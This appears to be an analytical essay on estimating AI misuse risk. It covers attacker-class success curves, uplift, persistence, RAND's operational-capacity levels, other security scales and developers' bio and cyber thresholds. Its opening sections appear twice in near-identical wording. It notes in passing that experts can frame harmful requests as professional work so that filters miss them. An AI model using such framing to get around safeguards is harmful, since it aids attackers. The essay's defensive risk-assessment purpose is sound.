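# AI misuse success curves by attacker type and resources

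## Success curves and why attackers need separate ones

A success curve gives the probability that an attempt to cause a particular harm succeeds, as a function of the attacker's effort. Analysts of AI misuse draw these curves to estimate how much an AI system adds to the danger from people who want to, for example, break into a power company's network or produce a dangerous pathogen. The added danger depends heavily on who the attacker is. A chatbot that explains laboratory technique may help someone with no laboratory experience a good deal but help a virologist very little. It therefore makes sense to draw a separate curve for each class of attacker: novices with little or no relevant training, skilled individuals who work alone, organised groups with a shared budget, and state programmes with specialist staff and years to work.

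Success curves are older than language models. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) wanted a measure of security like the one engineers have for reliability, which is based on how long a device runs before it fails. Time was a poor axis for security because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, and a bribe works or fails in an instant, with a chance that depends on its size. They proposed using effort instead. Their "effort-to-breach distribution" is a success curve under another name, and gives the probability that an attacker has broken in by the time she has spent a given amount of effort.

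### Attempt, success, effort, baseline, uplift

An attempt is a sustained try at one defined harmful outcome, so counting attempts requires a minimum level of effort. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which models how far a developer's safeguards deter would-be attackers, counts only novices who spend more than two weeks trying. It defines novices partly as having less than $30,000. The minimum effort chosen can greatly change the success rate. Suppose that 10,000 people a year ask a chatbot idle questions about poisons, 50 of them go on to work at it for months, and one succeeds. The success rate is 0.01% with no minimum and 2% if only those 50 count. Either rate can be used, provided the number of attempts is counted with the same minimum and nobody succeeds with less effort. Clymer and colleagues list that last condition among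 their assumptions, some of which they admit are false.

Success means reaching the defined outcome, so partial progress doesn't count, even though it can be valuable. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, an attacker tries passwords at random from a finite list. Each failure shortens the list, and she could sell what she has learned to someone else, who would then need less effort. An analyst who cares about such intermediate points should draw a separate curve for each, because changing the outcome that defines the original curve would make it impossible to compare with others.

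Effort is the working time, money, computation or number of tries that an attacker uses. Each figure needs a unit, since "ten times the effort" could mean ten evenings or ten million dollars. Littlewood and colleagues also counted the attacker's experience and ability as effort. That is unnecessary with separate attacker classes, because the choice of class already accounts for skill. Effort then includes only what an attacker can decide to increase at short notice.

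The baseline is the success curve of an attacker class without the AI system under assessment. Hong, Kleinman and Mathiowetz (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured part of such a curve directly by giving some novices the internet but no language model. For most harms, nobody has such a measurement. Assessors must also choose what "without" means. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use an attacker who makes little or no use of AI as their baseline. A developer about to release a new model needs a different comparison, because attackers would still have the older models if it were not released. A baseline without any AI will usually overstate the danger of the release, but a baseline that includes last year's models can make a long series of small increases in risk look harmless.

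Uplift is the change that the AI system makes to an attacker class relative to its baseline. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several meanings of the term and recommends naming the system, outcome, population and comparison every time. Even with those specified, uplift can be calculated in two ways. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as a ratio, the probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it. Clymer and colleagues use a difference in expected harm. A rise in the probability of success from 0.1% to 1% is a ratio of 10 and a difference of 0.9 percentage points, while a rise from 20% to 21% is a ratio of only 1.05 but a slightly larger difference of 1 point. The difference is what matters for counting victims, but a large ratio on a tiny baseline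 can be an early warning.

### Three ways a curve can change

Write $p_k(t)$ for the curve of class $k$: the probability that an attempt by a member of that class has succeeded by the time it has used up effort $t$. Because the curve counts everything up to $t$, it can rise or stay level but never fall. A toy version, with invented parameters, is enough to see what an AI system might do to it:

$$p_k(t) = c_k\left(1 - e^{-\lambda_k (t - d_k)}\right) \quad \text{for } t > d_k, \text{ and } 0 \text{ before that.}$$

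Here $d_k$ is the preparation an attacker needs before there is any chance of success, $\lambda_k$ governs how fast that chance then grows, and $c_k$ is the ceiling it approaches as the attacker continues.

A steeper curve (larger $\lambda_k$) means that each extra month adds more to the attacker's chance of success. An AI system that is good at diagnosing failed experiments or code would have roughly this effect. A curve shifted to the left (smaller $d_k$) means that the attacker makes the same progress sooner, by skipping some of the reading and false starts. A higher plateau (larger $c_k$) means that some attempts that would have failed however long the attacker kept trying now succeed, because the AI system supplies something that extra time could not.

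Which of these changes to expect probably depends on the class of attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that specialists are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than new basic competence, which suggests a steeper or shifted curve for them. A raised plateau seems more plausible for people who lacked something essential. This is an inference, and I don't expect it to hold for every harm.

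## Success curves and why attackers need separate ones

A success curve gives the probability that an attempt to cause a particular harm succeeds, as a function of the effort the attacker spends on it. Analysts of AI misuse draw these curves to estimate how much an AI system adds to the danger from people who want to do things like break into a power company's network or produce a dangerous pathogen. The added danger depends heavily on who the attacker is. A chatbot that explains laboratory technique may help someone with no lab experience a good deal but barely help a virologist. It therefore makes sense to draw a separate curve for each class of attacker: novices with little or no relevant training, skilled individuals who work alone, organised groups with a shared budget, and state programmes with specialist staff and years to spend.

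Success curves are older than language models. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) wanted a measure of security like the one engineers have for reliability, which is based on how long a device runs before it fails. Time works poorly for security because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, and a bribe works or fails in an instant, with a probability that depends on its size. They proposed measuring effort instead. Their "effort-to-breach distribution" is a success curve under another name, giving the probability that an attacker has broken in by the time she has spent a given amount of effort.

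### Attempt, success, effort, baseline, uplift

An attempt is a sustained try at one defined harmful outcome, so counting attempts requires a minimum level of effort. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which models how far a developer's safeguards deter would-be attackers, counts only novices who spend more than two weeks trying. Its novices also have less than $30,000. The choice of minimum can greatly change the success rate. Suppose 10,000 people a year ask a chatbot idle questions about poisons, 50 of them go on to work for months on using one, and one person succeeds. The success rate is 0.01% if all 10,000 count and 2% if only the 50 do. Either rate works if attempts are counted with the same minimum and nobody below it succeeds. Clymer and colleagues assume the second condition, though they acknowledge that some of their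 assumptions are false.

Success means reaching the defined outcome. Partial progress doesn't count, even though it can be valuable. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, an attacker tries passwords at random from a finite list. Every failure shortens the list, and she could sell what she has learned to someone else, who would then need less effort. An analyst who cares about such intermediate points should draw a separate curve for each, because changing the definition of success on the original curve would make it useless for comparison.

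Effort is the working time, money, computation or number of tries an attacker uses. Any figure for effort needs a unit, since "ten times the effort" could mean ten evenings or ten million dollars. Littlewood and colleagues also included the attacker's experience and ability in effort. That is unnecessary when each class of attacker has its own curve, because the choice of class already accounts for skill. Effort then covers only what an attacker can decide to increase at short notice.

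The baseline is an attacker class's success curve without the AI system under assessment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and Mathiowetz, 2026) measured part of such a curve directly by giving some novices the internet but no language model. Assessors also have to choose which other AI systems, if any, the baseline includes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses an attacker who makes little or no use of AI. A developer about to release a new model instead needs to know what it adds to the older models, which attackers already have and would keep without the release. A baseline without any AI will usually make the new release look more dangerous than it is, while one that includes last year's models can make a long series of small increases in risk look harmless.

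Uplift is the change that the AI system makes to an attacker class relative to its baseline. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several meanings of the word and recommends naming the system, the outcome, the population and the comparison every time. Even then, two analysts can report the same change differently. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as the probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it, while Clymer and colleagues use the difference in expected harm. A rise from 0.1% to 1% and a rise from 20% to 21% are similar as differences, at 0.9 and 1 percentage points, but their ratios are 10 and 1.05. The difference is what matters for counting victims, but a large ratio on a tiny baseline can be an early warning.

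### How a curve can change

Write $p_k(t)$ for the curve of class $k$: the probability that an attempt by a member of that class has succeeded by the time it has used up effort $t$. Because the curve counts everything up to $t$, it can rise or stay level but never fall. A toy version is enough to see what an AI system might do to it:

$$p_k(t) = c_k\left(1 - e^{-\lambda_k (t - d_k)}\right) \quad \text{for } t > d_k, \text{ and } 0 \text{ before that.}$$

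Here $d_k$ is the preparation an attacker needs before there is any chance of success, $\lambda_k$ determines how fast that chance then grows, and $c_k$ is the ceiling the chance approaches however long the attacker continues.

A steeper curve (larger $\lambda_k$) means that each extra month adds more to the attacker's chance of success. An AI system that is good at diagnosing failed experiments or code would have roughly this effect. A curve shifted to the left (smaller $d_k$) means that the attacker reaches the same chance of success sooner, by skipping some of the reading and false starts. A higher plateau (larger $c_k$) means that some attempts now succeed that would have failed however long the attacker kept trying, because the AI system supplies something that extra time would not have provided.

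How the curve changes probably depends on the attacker's class. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, says that specialists are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than new basic competence, which suggests that their curve would steepen or shift. A raised plateau seems more plausible for people who lacked essential knowledge. If they lacked a material or a machine, advice may not raise the plateau at all.

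Real curves are less regular than the formula. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, drew on intrusion experiments to propose that attackers go through three phases. They rarely succeed while learning, then succeed at a steady rate using standard attacks, then rarely succeed again once those run out and they have to invent new ones. That would make the curve S-shaped. Littlewood and colleagues had already noted that attackers try their best ideas first, which lowers their success rate over time, but also learn from failure, which raises it. They also doubted that unlimited effort guarantees a breach, so it is reasonable to allow for a plateau below 100%.

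### How long attackers keep trying

From a curve one can read what would happen if somebody spent two years on an attempt, and nothing about whether anybody would. A 10% chance of success after five years of work is no risk at all if everyone gives up in the spring. The missing piece is the persistence distribution $f_k(t)$, which describes how the effort that attackers of class $k$ will spend before giving up is spread across attempts. The average success of the class is then

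$$P_k = \int_0^\infty p_k(t)\, f_k(t)\, dt.$$

The integral multiplies the chance of success at each level of effort by the share of attackers who would stop at that level, then adds up the results. Clymer and colleagues use this integral with a "willingness to pay" distribution as $f_k$, and multiply it by the expected number of attempts and the damage per success to get a risk.

An example with invented numbers shows how much attackers' persistence matters. The baseline success curve has three months of preparation, a rate of 0.1 per month and a ceiling of 10%. One AI system doubles the rate, another cuts preparation to one month, and a third doubles the ceiling. In an impatient class of attackers, 90% give up after 2 months, 9% after 12 and 1% after 60. In a persistent class, the shares are 20%, 30% and 50%.

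| Curve | Success by 2 months | By 12 months | By 60 months | Average, impatient class | Average, persistent class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% | 5.9% | 10.0% | 0.63% | 6.8% |
| Steeper | 0% | 8.3% | 10.0% | 0.85% | 7.5% |
| Shifted | 1.0% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 1.56% | 7.2% |
| Higher plateau | 0% | 11.9% | 19.9% | 1.27% | 13.5% |

The same baseline curve gives persistent attackers an average success more than ten times as high as impatient attackers. The ranking of the AI systems also changes. In the hands of impatient attackers, the most dangerous system is the one that saves two months, because most of them would otherwise quit before they had any chance of success. Persistent attackers gain little from the two months, but the system with the higher ceiling doubles their success.

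How a given amount of effort is divided among attackers also matters. The simplest model that Littlewood and colleagues considered assumes that attackers are similar and independent, and succeed purely at random. Only the total effort then counts, so a thousand people who spend a day each are as dangerous as one person who spends a thousand days. They were sceptical of this, and it is false for any harm that needs preparation. If an attack requires three months of groundwork, none of the thousand one-day attackers can succeed.

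The integral implicitly assumes that patient and impatient members of a class share one curve. If the people who keep going for years are also the most capable, the integral is too low, and it would be better to split the class. An AI system may change $f_k$ as well as $p_k$, because someone who sees early progress has a reason to continue.

### What one average hides

Suppose a thousand people attempt the same harm, 980 of them novices and 20 experts, and each figure below is already averaged over persistence. The numbers are again invented.

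| | 980 novices | 20 experts | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.1% | 20% | 0.98 + 4.00 = 4.98 |
| With system A | 1% | 21% | 9.80 + 4.20 = 14.0 |
| With system B | 0.1% | 65.1% | 0.98 + 13.02 = 14.0 |

Pooling all attackers shows the success rate rising from about 0.5% to 1.4% with either system, an uplift of 2.8 that doesn't match the uplift for any group of attackers. System A makes novices ten times as successful and leaves experts about as successful as before, while System B more than triples the success of experts and doesn't help novices.

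Systems A and B call for different safeguards. Nearly all the extra successes under system A come from people who could not succeed without the model, so refusals and filters that stop plain requests for step-by-step help would probably remove most of the added danger. Those measures would do less against system B. Experts can phrase a request as ordinary professional work and need only the hard parts answered, so the developer would have to consider who gets access to the specialist capability. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares the harmful outcome to a gate and what an attacker already has to a ladder. The same model adds different rungs for a novice, an expert, an organisation and a state. CSIS recommends testing each of these with and without a model, and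 aiming safeguards at the barrier that AI weakens.

Testing only one class of attacker would be misleading here. A trial on novices, however large, would make system B look harmless. A trial on experts would almost certainly miss the effect of system A, because reliably distinguishing a 20% success rate from 21% takes about 25,000 experts in each arm. The pooled figure also applies only to the mix of attackers it was calculated from. With 40 experts and 960 novices, system A gives 18 expected successes and system B gives 27.

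### Curves that flatten because people leave

Pooling can distort the shape of a curve as well as its height. Suppose that, among the same thousand attackers, each expert has a constant 10% chance of success per month, each novice has a constant 0.1% chance, and attackers stop only when they succeed. About 0.30% of the pool succeeds in the first month. Two years later, the monthly rate among those still trying is 0.12%, because most of the experts have succeeded and left, and nearly everyone remaining is a novice. The pooled success curve therefore climbs quickly and then flattens, and an analyst could easily mistake this for evidence that persistence stops helping or that defences get better against a long campaign.

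A population's combined rate can change even when the rate within each group stays constant. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give the example of released convicts, who as a group reoffend less the longer they have been out. Each man's risk may fall over time, or the group may mix men who will almost certainly reoffend with men who almost certainly won't, each with a constant risk, and the high-risk men return to prison early. In one of their calculations, 80% of the population has a rate of 0.06 and the rest 0.01, and the combined rate falls from 0.05 towards 0.01 although neither group changes. If a subgroup is immune, the combined rate can even rise and then fall while everyone else's risk keeps rising. Similarly, an apparent plateau in attackers' success may come from combining people who could never have succeeded with others who are still improving. Vaupel and Yashin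 warn that taking the combined pattern at face value can lead to bad policy wherever an intervention depends on how individuals respond.

The same effect appears in tests of AI systems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that a model's failure rate on any single problem shrinks exponentially with repeated attempts, but the average over many problems improves only as a power law, which is much slower, because a few very hard problems come to account for most of the remaining failures. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) examines how success falls as tasks get longer. Its horizontal axis is task length and the event is a failure, but mixing works the same way. The human testers in Ord's data succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant risk of failure per minute would then give a success rate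 of about 6% at twelve hours, but theirs was still above 20%. People may be good at recovering from mistakes, or, as Ord noted, the curve may average over people of different ability.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a falling, a constant and a rising risk of failure within a task can produce the same curve, at least for a common family of curves, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish between them. Measuring how often an agent that solves a task once solves it again can, but this also requires assumptions, chiefly that the runs are independent of each other once the task is fixed. Zhao wrote partly in reply to Ord, who by 2026 had come to think that an agent's risk does decline as a task goes on. Repeated runs are harder to use with human attackers because people learn between tries, so the most practical protection is to sort attackers by ability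 before drawing any curve.

### Differences between attackers and ignorance about them

Even in a well-sorted class, some attackers are more able than others, and this variation is different from uncertainty about the class's curve. Suppose an analyst gives a class a 10% chance of success. One member in ten may have the necessary ability, in which case a hundred attempts produce about ten successes. Or the members may all be alike, and the analyst thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that people of this kind can succeed at all. A hundred attempts then produce either a hundred successes or none. The expected number is ten in both cases, but only uncertainty about the whole class makes the catastrophic outcome of a hundred successes a real possibility. A good experiment can reduce that uncertainty, but not the variation among members. Murray and colleagues collect intervals from experts that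 express uncertainty about a parameter ("epistemic" uncertainty) and exclude natural variation in it ("aleatory" uncertainty). A simulation can keep the two separate by drawing a possible curve in an outer loop and simulating individual attackers in an inner loop. Murray and colleagues mention this method but do not use it, for simplicity.

### The order of the work

An estimate starts by describing each class of attacker, because analysts need that description to recruit test subjects or question experts. Next come trials with volunteers, first with novices, who are easy to find, and then with skilled people as well, to see whether the model helps more or less as skill increases. Volunteers have fixed hours and hardly any budget, so the analyst has to extend their curves to attackers with money, computing power and patience. The analyst also has to correct for the model each class can get,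 including its safeguards. Organised groups and state programmes will not take part in trials, so their curves have to come from expert judgement and past cases. It makes sense to add the classes together only after these steps, weighting each by its number of attempts and the damage a success would do.

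## Choosing the attacker classes

Three tests help an analyst decide whether an attacker class is worth keeping. First, its success curve should differ from the next class's by more than the analyst's uncertainty about either, or the extra curve adds work and no information. Second, someone has to be able to count its members, or at least their attempts. Third, the analyst needs a way to learn about the curve, either by testing people who resemble the members or by asking specialists who know them. "Sophisticated adversaries" fails all three tests. "People with a biology degree who have never worked in a laboratory" does much better, because universities publish how many people graduate (though not how many of them mean harm) and volunteers for testing are easy to find.

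### RAND's five levels

RAND, an American research organisation, defined a five-level scale of attackers in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on protecting the trained parameters of AI models from theft. The levels are OC1 to OC5, where OC stands for "operational capacity". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to the theft of research ideas and reproduces the definitions unchanged.

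| Level | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure, no access to the target |
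| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access, or, for the insider, significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in cyber security, human intelligence, physical operations and so on | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications |
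| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The same state resources, plus infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Hobbyist hackers mostly fall in OC1 and individual professional hackers in OC2. OC3 includes well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations and disgruntled employees. RAND puts many foreign intelligence agencies in OC4 and estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers the few operations that matter most to the most capable states.

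The budget grows a million times from OC1 to OC5 and the staff a thousand times, but the money is a poor guide to what the upper levels can do. At OC4, $10 million spread over 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, which would barely cover salaries. An OC4 operation is dangerous mostly because of infrastructure that somebody paid for earlier. RAND similarly notes that states develop tools and reuse them many times, so one more attack costs them much less than it would cost someone starting from nothing. A private individual with $10 million therefore can't simply buy an OC4 operation.

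The definitions are also upper bounds. Each one describes operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" a benchmark team, and RAND treats the levels as thresholds along a continuum. An OC2 operation could be anything from slightly better than OC1 to a capable professional working for several weeks, so an analyst who gives every OC2 operation the benchmark's chance of success will overestimate how many succeed. Even the OC1 benchmark has some professional expertise, so a novice with no training counts as a weak example of OC1.

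RAND's scale is awkward for success curves because each level combines a type of attacker with an amount of effort. Skill, infrastructure and access belong to the attacker class, while time and money are the horizontal axis of the curve. "Ten professionals for several months with $1 million" is therefore one point on the curve of a ten-person professional team, which might also give up after a week or carry on for three years. An analyst who wants to use RAND's levels as classes can keep the staff, infrastructure and access from each definition and let time and budget vary. The time and budget in RAND's definition then mark a point on the curve where experts have at least thought about what such a team can do.

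RAND interviewed 32 experts and used their views to score, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each of 38 attack methods is at each level, but these scores are not probabilities. Each score describes a single operation against an average technology company with only commonplace security. A method counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the model's parameters, even if more steps remain. The score also reflects the attacker's willingness to go ahead, given the cost and the danger. Including willingness makes sense for planning defences, but a risk estimate would then count it twice, because the persistence distribution and the number of attempts already allow for attackers who decide not to bother.

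RAND's security levels also lack the probabilities needed for the vertical axis of a success curve. Level 2, for example, is for a system that can "likely" thwart most OC2 attacks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety policies, objects that this definition describes the attacker with numbers but gives no probability for "likely".

### From operations to attackers

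RAND's levels classify operations, so the same attacker can appear at several levels in one year. An experienced hacker who sends the same crude attack to thousands of targets is running OC1 operations, and a capable group that spends little effort on a minor target is running an OC2 operation. The titles in the table are only examples of who might run an operation at each level, and RAND says the definition overrides the title. "OC4 actor" is shorthand for an organisation whose best routine work reaches OC4, but most of its operations may be well below that level.

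Modellers need to convert between the two because evidence about numbers tends to concern actors (how many criminal groups there are), while the chance of success depends on the operation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates the number of attackers separately from how often each one attacks, which is the first part of the conversion. The second part is to split each attacker's operations by level. If there are $M_a$ actors of type $a$, and each runs $r_{a,j}$ operations a year at level $j$, the number of operations at that level is

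$$N_j = \sum_a M_a\, r_{a,j}.$$

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Type of actor | How many | OC2 operations each | OC3 operations each | OC4 operations each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance hackers | 2,000 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Criminal groups | 50 | 40 | 4 | 0 |
| State agencies | 5 | 200 | 50 | 100 |
| Total operations | | 9,000 | 450 | 500 |

States run 250 of the 450 OC3 operations, even though that level's title mentions only cybercrime syndicates and insiders. An analyst who relied on the title would attribute all 450 to criminals and misjudge anything that depends on who the attacker is, such as which AI models the attacker can get or what the attacker will do with a stolen file.

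The conversion also works in the other direction. Suppose an OC2 operation succeeds 1% of the time and an OC3 operation 10% of the time. Each criminal group then expects 0.4 successes a year from its 40 small operations and another 0.4 from its four large ones, for an average success rate of 1.8%. If an AI system lets the group raise ten of its small operations to OC3 quality, the average rises to 3.9%, even though the rate at each level hasn't changed. A model with fixed success rates per level will miss this increase unless it lets the mix of operations change.

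The arithmetic assumes that an OC3 operation is the same whoever runs it, which is only roughly true. A state agency that spends little on a minor target can still use the tools it built for major ones, so its small operations probably succeed more often than a freelancer's. I would separate state and non-state operations even at the same level, if there is enough evidence.

### Two older scales

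The 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rates an adversary's capability from very low to very high, based on expertise, resources and opportunities. An adversary rated very low has very limited amounts of all three. A moderate one can support multiple successful attacks, and a very high one can make such attacks continuous and coordinated. The guide has separate scales for intent and for how closely the adversary targets a particular organisation.

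Separating capability from intent is a good idea, and RAND's feasibility scores would be easier to use in a risk estimate if they did the same. But the NIST levels are hard to turn into attacker classes. The guide gives each level a numerical range, such as 21 to 79 out of 100 for moderate, and these ratings don't correspond to amounts of staff or money, or to probabilities. Two analysts could easily disagree about whether a gang's resources are "moderate" or "significant", and neither could count the moderate adversaries. The guide's list of threat sources is more useful. It separates individuals, groups, organisations and nation-states, and divides individuals into outsiders and ordinary, trusted and privileged insiders.

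The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards, takes a more numerical approach. Its evaluation manual, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation*, assigns points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment that an attack needs. In version 3.1, a total of 0 to 9 points means the attack needs only "basic" attack potential. The higher bands are "enhanced-basic" (10 to 13), "moderate" (14 to 19), "high" (20 to 24) and "beyond high" (25 or more).

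This example compares an abstract attack on a certified device without AI to the same attack with an AI system that halves the time and lowers the expertise required. The AI system's effect is invented, but the points come from the manual.

| Factor | Without AI | Points | With AI | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to two months | 7 | Up to one month | 4 |
| Expertise | One expert | 6 | A proficient person | 3 |
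| Knowledge of the target | Restricted, shared only under confidentiality agreements | 3 | The same | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy | 1 | The same | 1 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 | The same | 0 |
| Total | | 17 (moderate) | | 11 (enhanced-basic) |

The attack has dropped a level, and the table shows where the drop came from. An analyst who believes that a model helps with expertise but can't supply confidential documents can change only the expertise row. RAND's scale doesn't allow this because it combines everything into one number from 1 to 5.

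The total, however, loses differences between attackers that the classes need to preserve. An attack that takes an expert two months scores 17 in the table, as does one that takes a layman six months with public information, unlimited access and standard equipment. These attackers have very different success curves, and an AI system might help one and not the other. The time scale also stops at "more than six months", which earns 19 points, so a state programme that works for a decade scores no higher for time than someone who works for seven months.

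The analyst can avoid both problems by keeping the separate factors and ignoring the total. Expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment are a reasonable checklist for describing a class, and time goes back on the axis. The list needs additions for harms other than hacking. CSIS includes materials, personnel, authority and a distribution network among the things an attacker may already have, and in biology the materials may matter more than anything a computer could provide.

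### The attackers in developers' thresholds

AI developers define their own attacker classes when they set thresholds, the capability levels that trigger stronger safeguards. These definitions matter because they determine whom a developer recruits for tests, and those tests are often the only measurements available.

OpenAI's current published thresholds come from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. A model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives "novice" actors meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The framework defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" and measures the help against the tools available in 2021, before the public had capable chatbots. A model reaches "Critical" if it either enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or can, once connected to laboratory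 equipment, carry out the whole engineering or synthesis process for a regulated or new biological threat without a human.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers significant help for individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce known kinds of weapons. CB-2 covers novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Anthropic's example of a CB-2 attacker is a moderately resourced team backed by experts, whereas OpenAI's Critical level refers to a single expert.

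At both companies, the lower threshold concerns models that help people with basic training produce known weapons, and the upper one concerns models that help experts produce new weapons. Neither clearly covers a model that helps experts produce known weapons. System B in the earlier example, which helped only experts, could therefore add many expected successes without crossing either threshold. Experts can probably make some known agents without help already, and the companies may have assumed this was true of known agents in general. But an expert with a 20% chance of success could still improve a lot with a model's help.

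A novice in OpenAI's definition has a basic technical background, so a trial on people with no scientific training could find no effect even if novices in OpenAI's sense benefit. A High label is weak evidence about the novice curve, because a developer can apply it before anyone has measured a benefit to novices. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, it treated the system as High in biology as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

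OpenAI's cyber thresholds don't specify the attacker's skill level. High means that the model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. One of the two versions of Critical is that a model with tools can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. Leaving out the attacker's skill makes some sense, because if the model needs no human help, the skill of the person who starts it should matter little, and the curves for novices and experts should move closer together. Novices and experts would still differ in what they can pay for, how long they persist and whether they can get the model at all.

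Some other developers name an attacker in their cyber thresholds. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) collected the published wording in January 2026 for *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. Amazon's threshold concerns a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations, and Microsoft's concerns a "low- to medium-skilled actor". Anthropic's policy at the time and Google's named no attacker in their cyber thresholds, and Meta based its thresholds on outcomes such as large-scale fraud. Amazon's definition is the easiest to test, because people who fit it can be found in a university security course. It's much less clear whom to recruit for Microsoft's. Jackson and colleagues object that industry thresholds typically lack grounding in specific threat models, and these definitions largely support that objection.

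Thresholds also change, so an analyst should record which version a test was designed for. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after a model called Astra neared the Critical cyber threshold. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the threshold, and described it more plainly as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". That sounds slightly weaker than "without human intervention", since a person could set the direction and leave the steps to the model. OpenAI still used the same labels in November, when it released a specialised security model, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

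### Insiders, hired experts and rich amateurs

Some attackers, most clearly insiders, don't fit on any single scale. RAND puts insiders in OC3 with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although the defences only partly overlap. That grouping is reasonable for buying defences but bad for a success curve. A disgruntled employee may have no budget and modest skills, but starts inside the organisation, so on the toy curve they need very little preparation and may have a low ceiling. The syndicate, with ten professionals and a million dollars, starts outside and needs a lot of preparation, but can go further.

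The grouping also affects RAND's feasibility scores, because RAND gives OC3 the score of whichever member of the level is best at each method. That might be the employee for bribing a colleague and the syndicate for breaking encryption. An analyst who combined the OC3 scores along a chain of steps would be modelling an attacker with both the employee's access and the syndicate's tools, which hardly anyone has. A syndicate can get both by recruiting an employee, but then the recruitment is a step with its own chance of failure. Insiders should have their own class wherever access is a large part of the difficulty. They pass the counting test unusually well, because an organisation knows how many people hold its passwords or work in its laboratories.

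Because attackers can hire experts, I think the unit of analysis should be the attempt, including everyone working on it. If a novice hires a virologist in the first month, the attempt has a virologist on it from then on, and the novice's lack of training hardly matters. The analyst can handle this in either of two ways, but using both would count the same attempt twice. The first is to put the attempt in the skilled class, which works if the count of attempts in that class includes those with hired experts as well as those by experts acting on their own initiative. The second is to keep it in the novice class and treat hiring as something the novice spends money on, in which case the novice curve jumps at the price of an expert.

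How much hiring matters depends on the market for the skills an attacker needs. Cyber attackers can buy a lot of skill ready-made. Jackson and colleagues describe criminals with no expertise in cryptography selling ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, as a service to others. A comparable market for help with biological weapons is unlikely. A would-be attacker has to find a willing expert, and anyone they approach might go to the police. Money therefore moves this attacker along the curve much more slowly, and the estimate should also include the higher chance of being caught.

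A rich person with no skill is difficult to classify for the same reason. On RAND's scale, a lone amateur with $10 million belongs in OC1 by staff and expertise but in OC4 by budget. RAND acknowledges that attackers differ in funding, expertise, size, access and infrastructure, and that a single scale simplifies this. It advises readers to find the level that fits best and adjust, but no level fits the rich amateur well. If the person can buy skill, they soon resemble a small organised group. Otherwise, they can only buy equipment they can't use properly, and the ceiling of the curve stays low.

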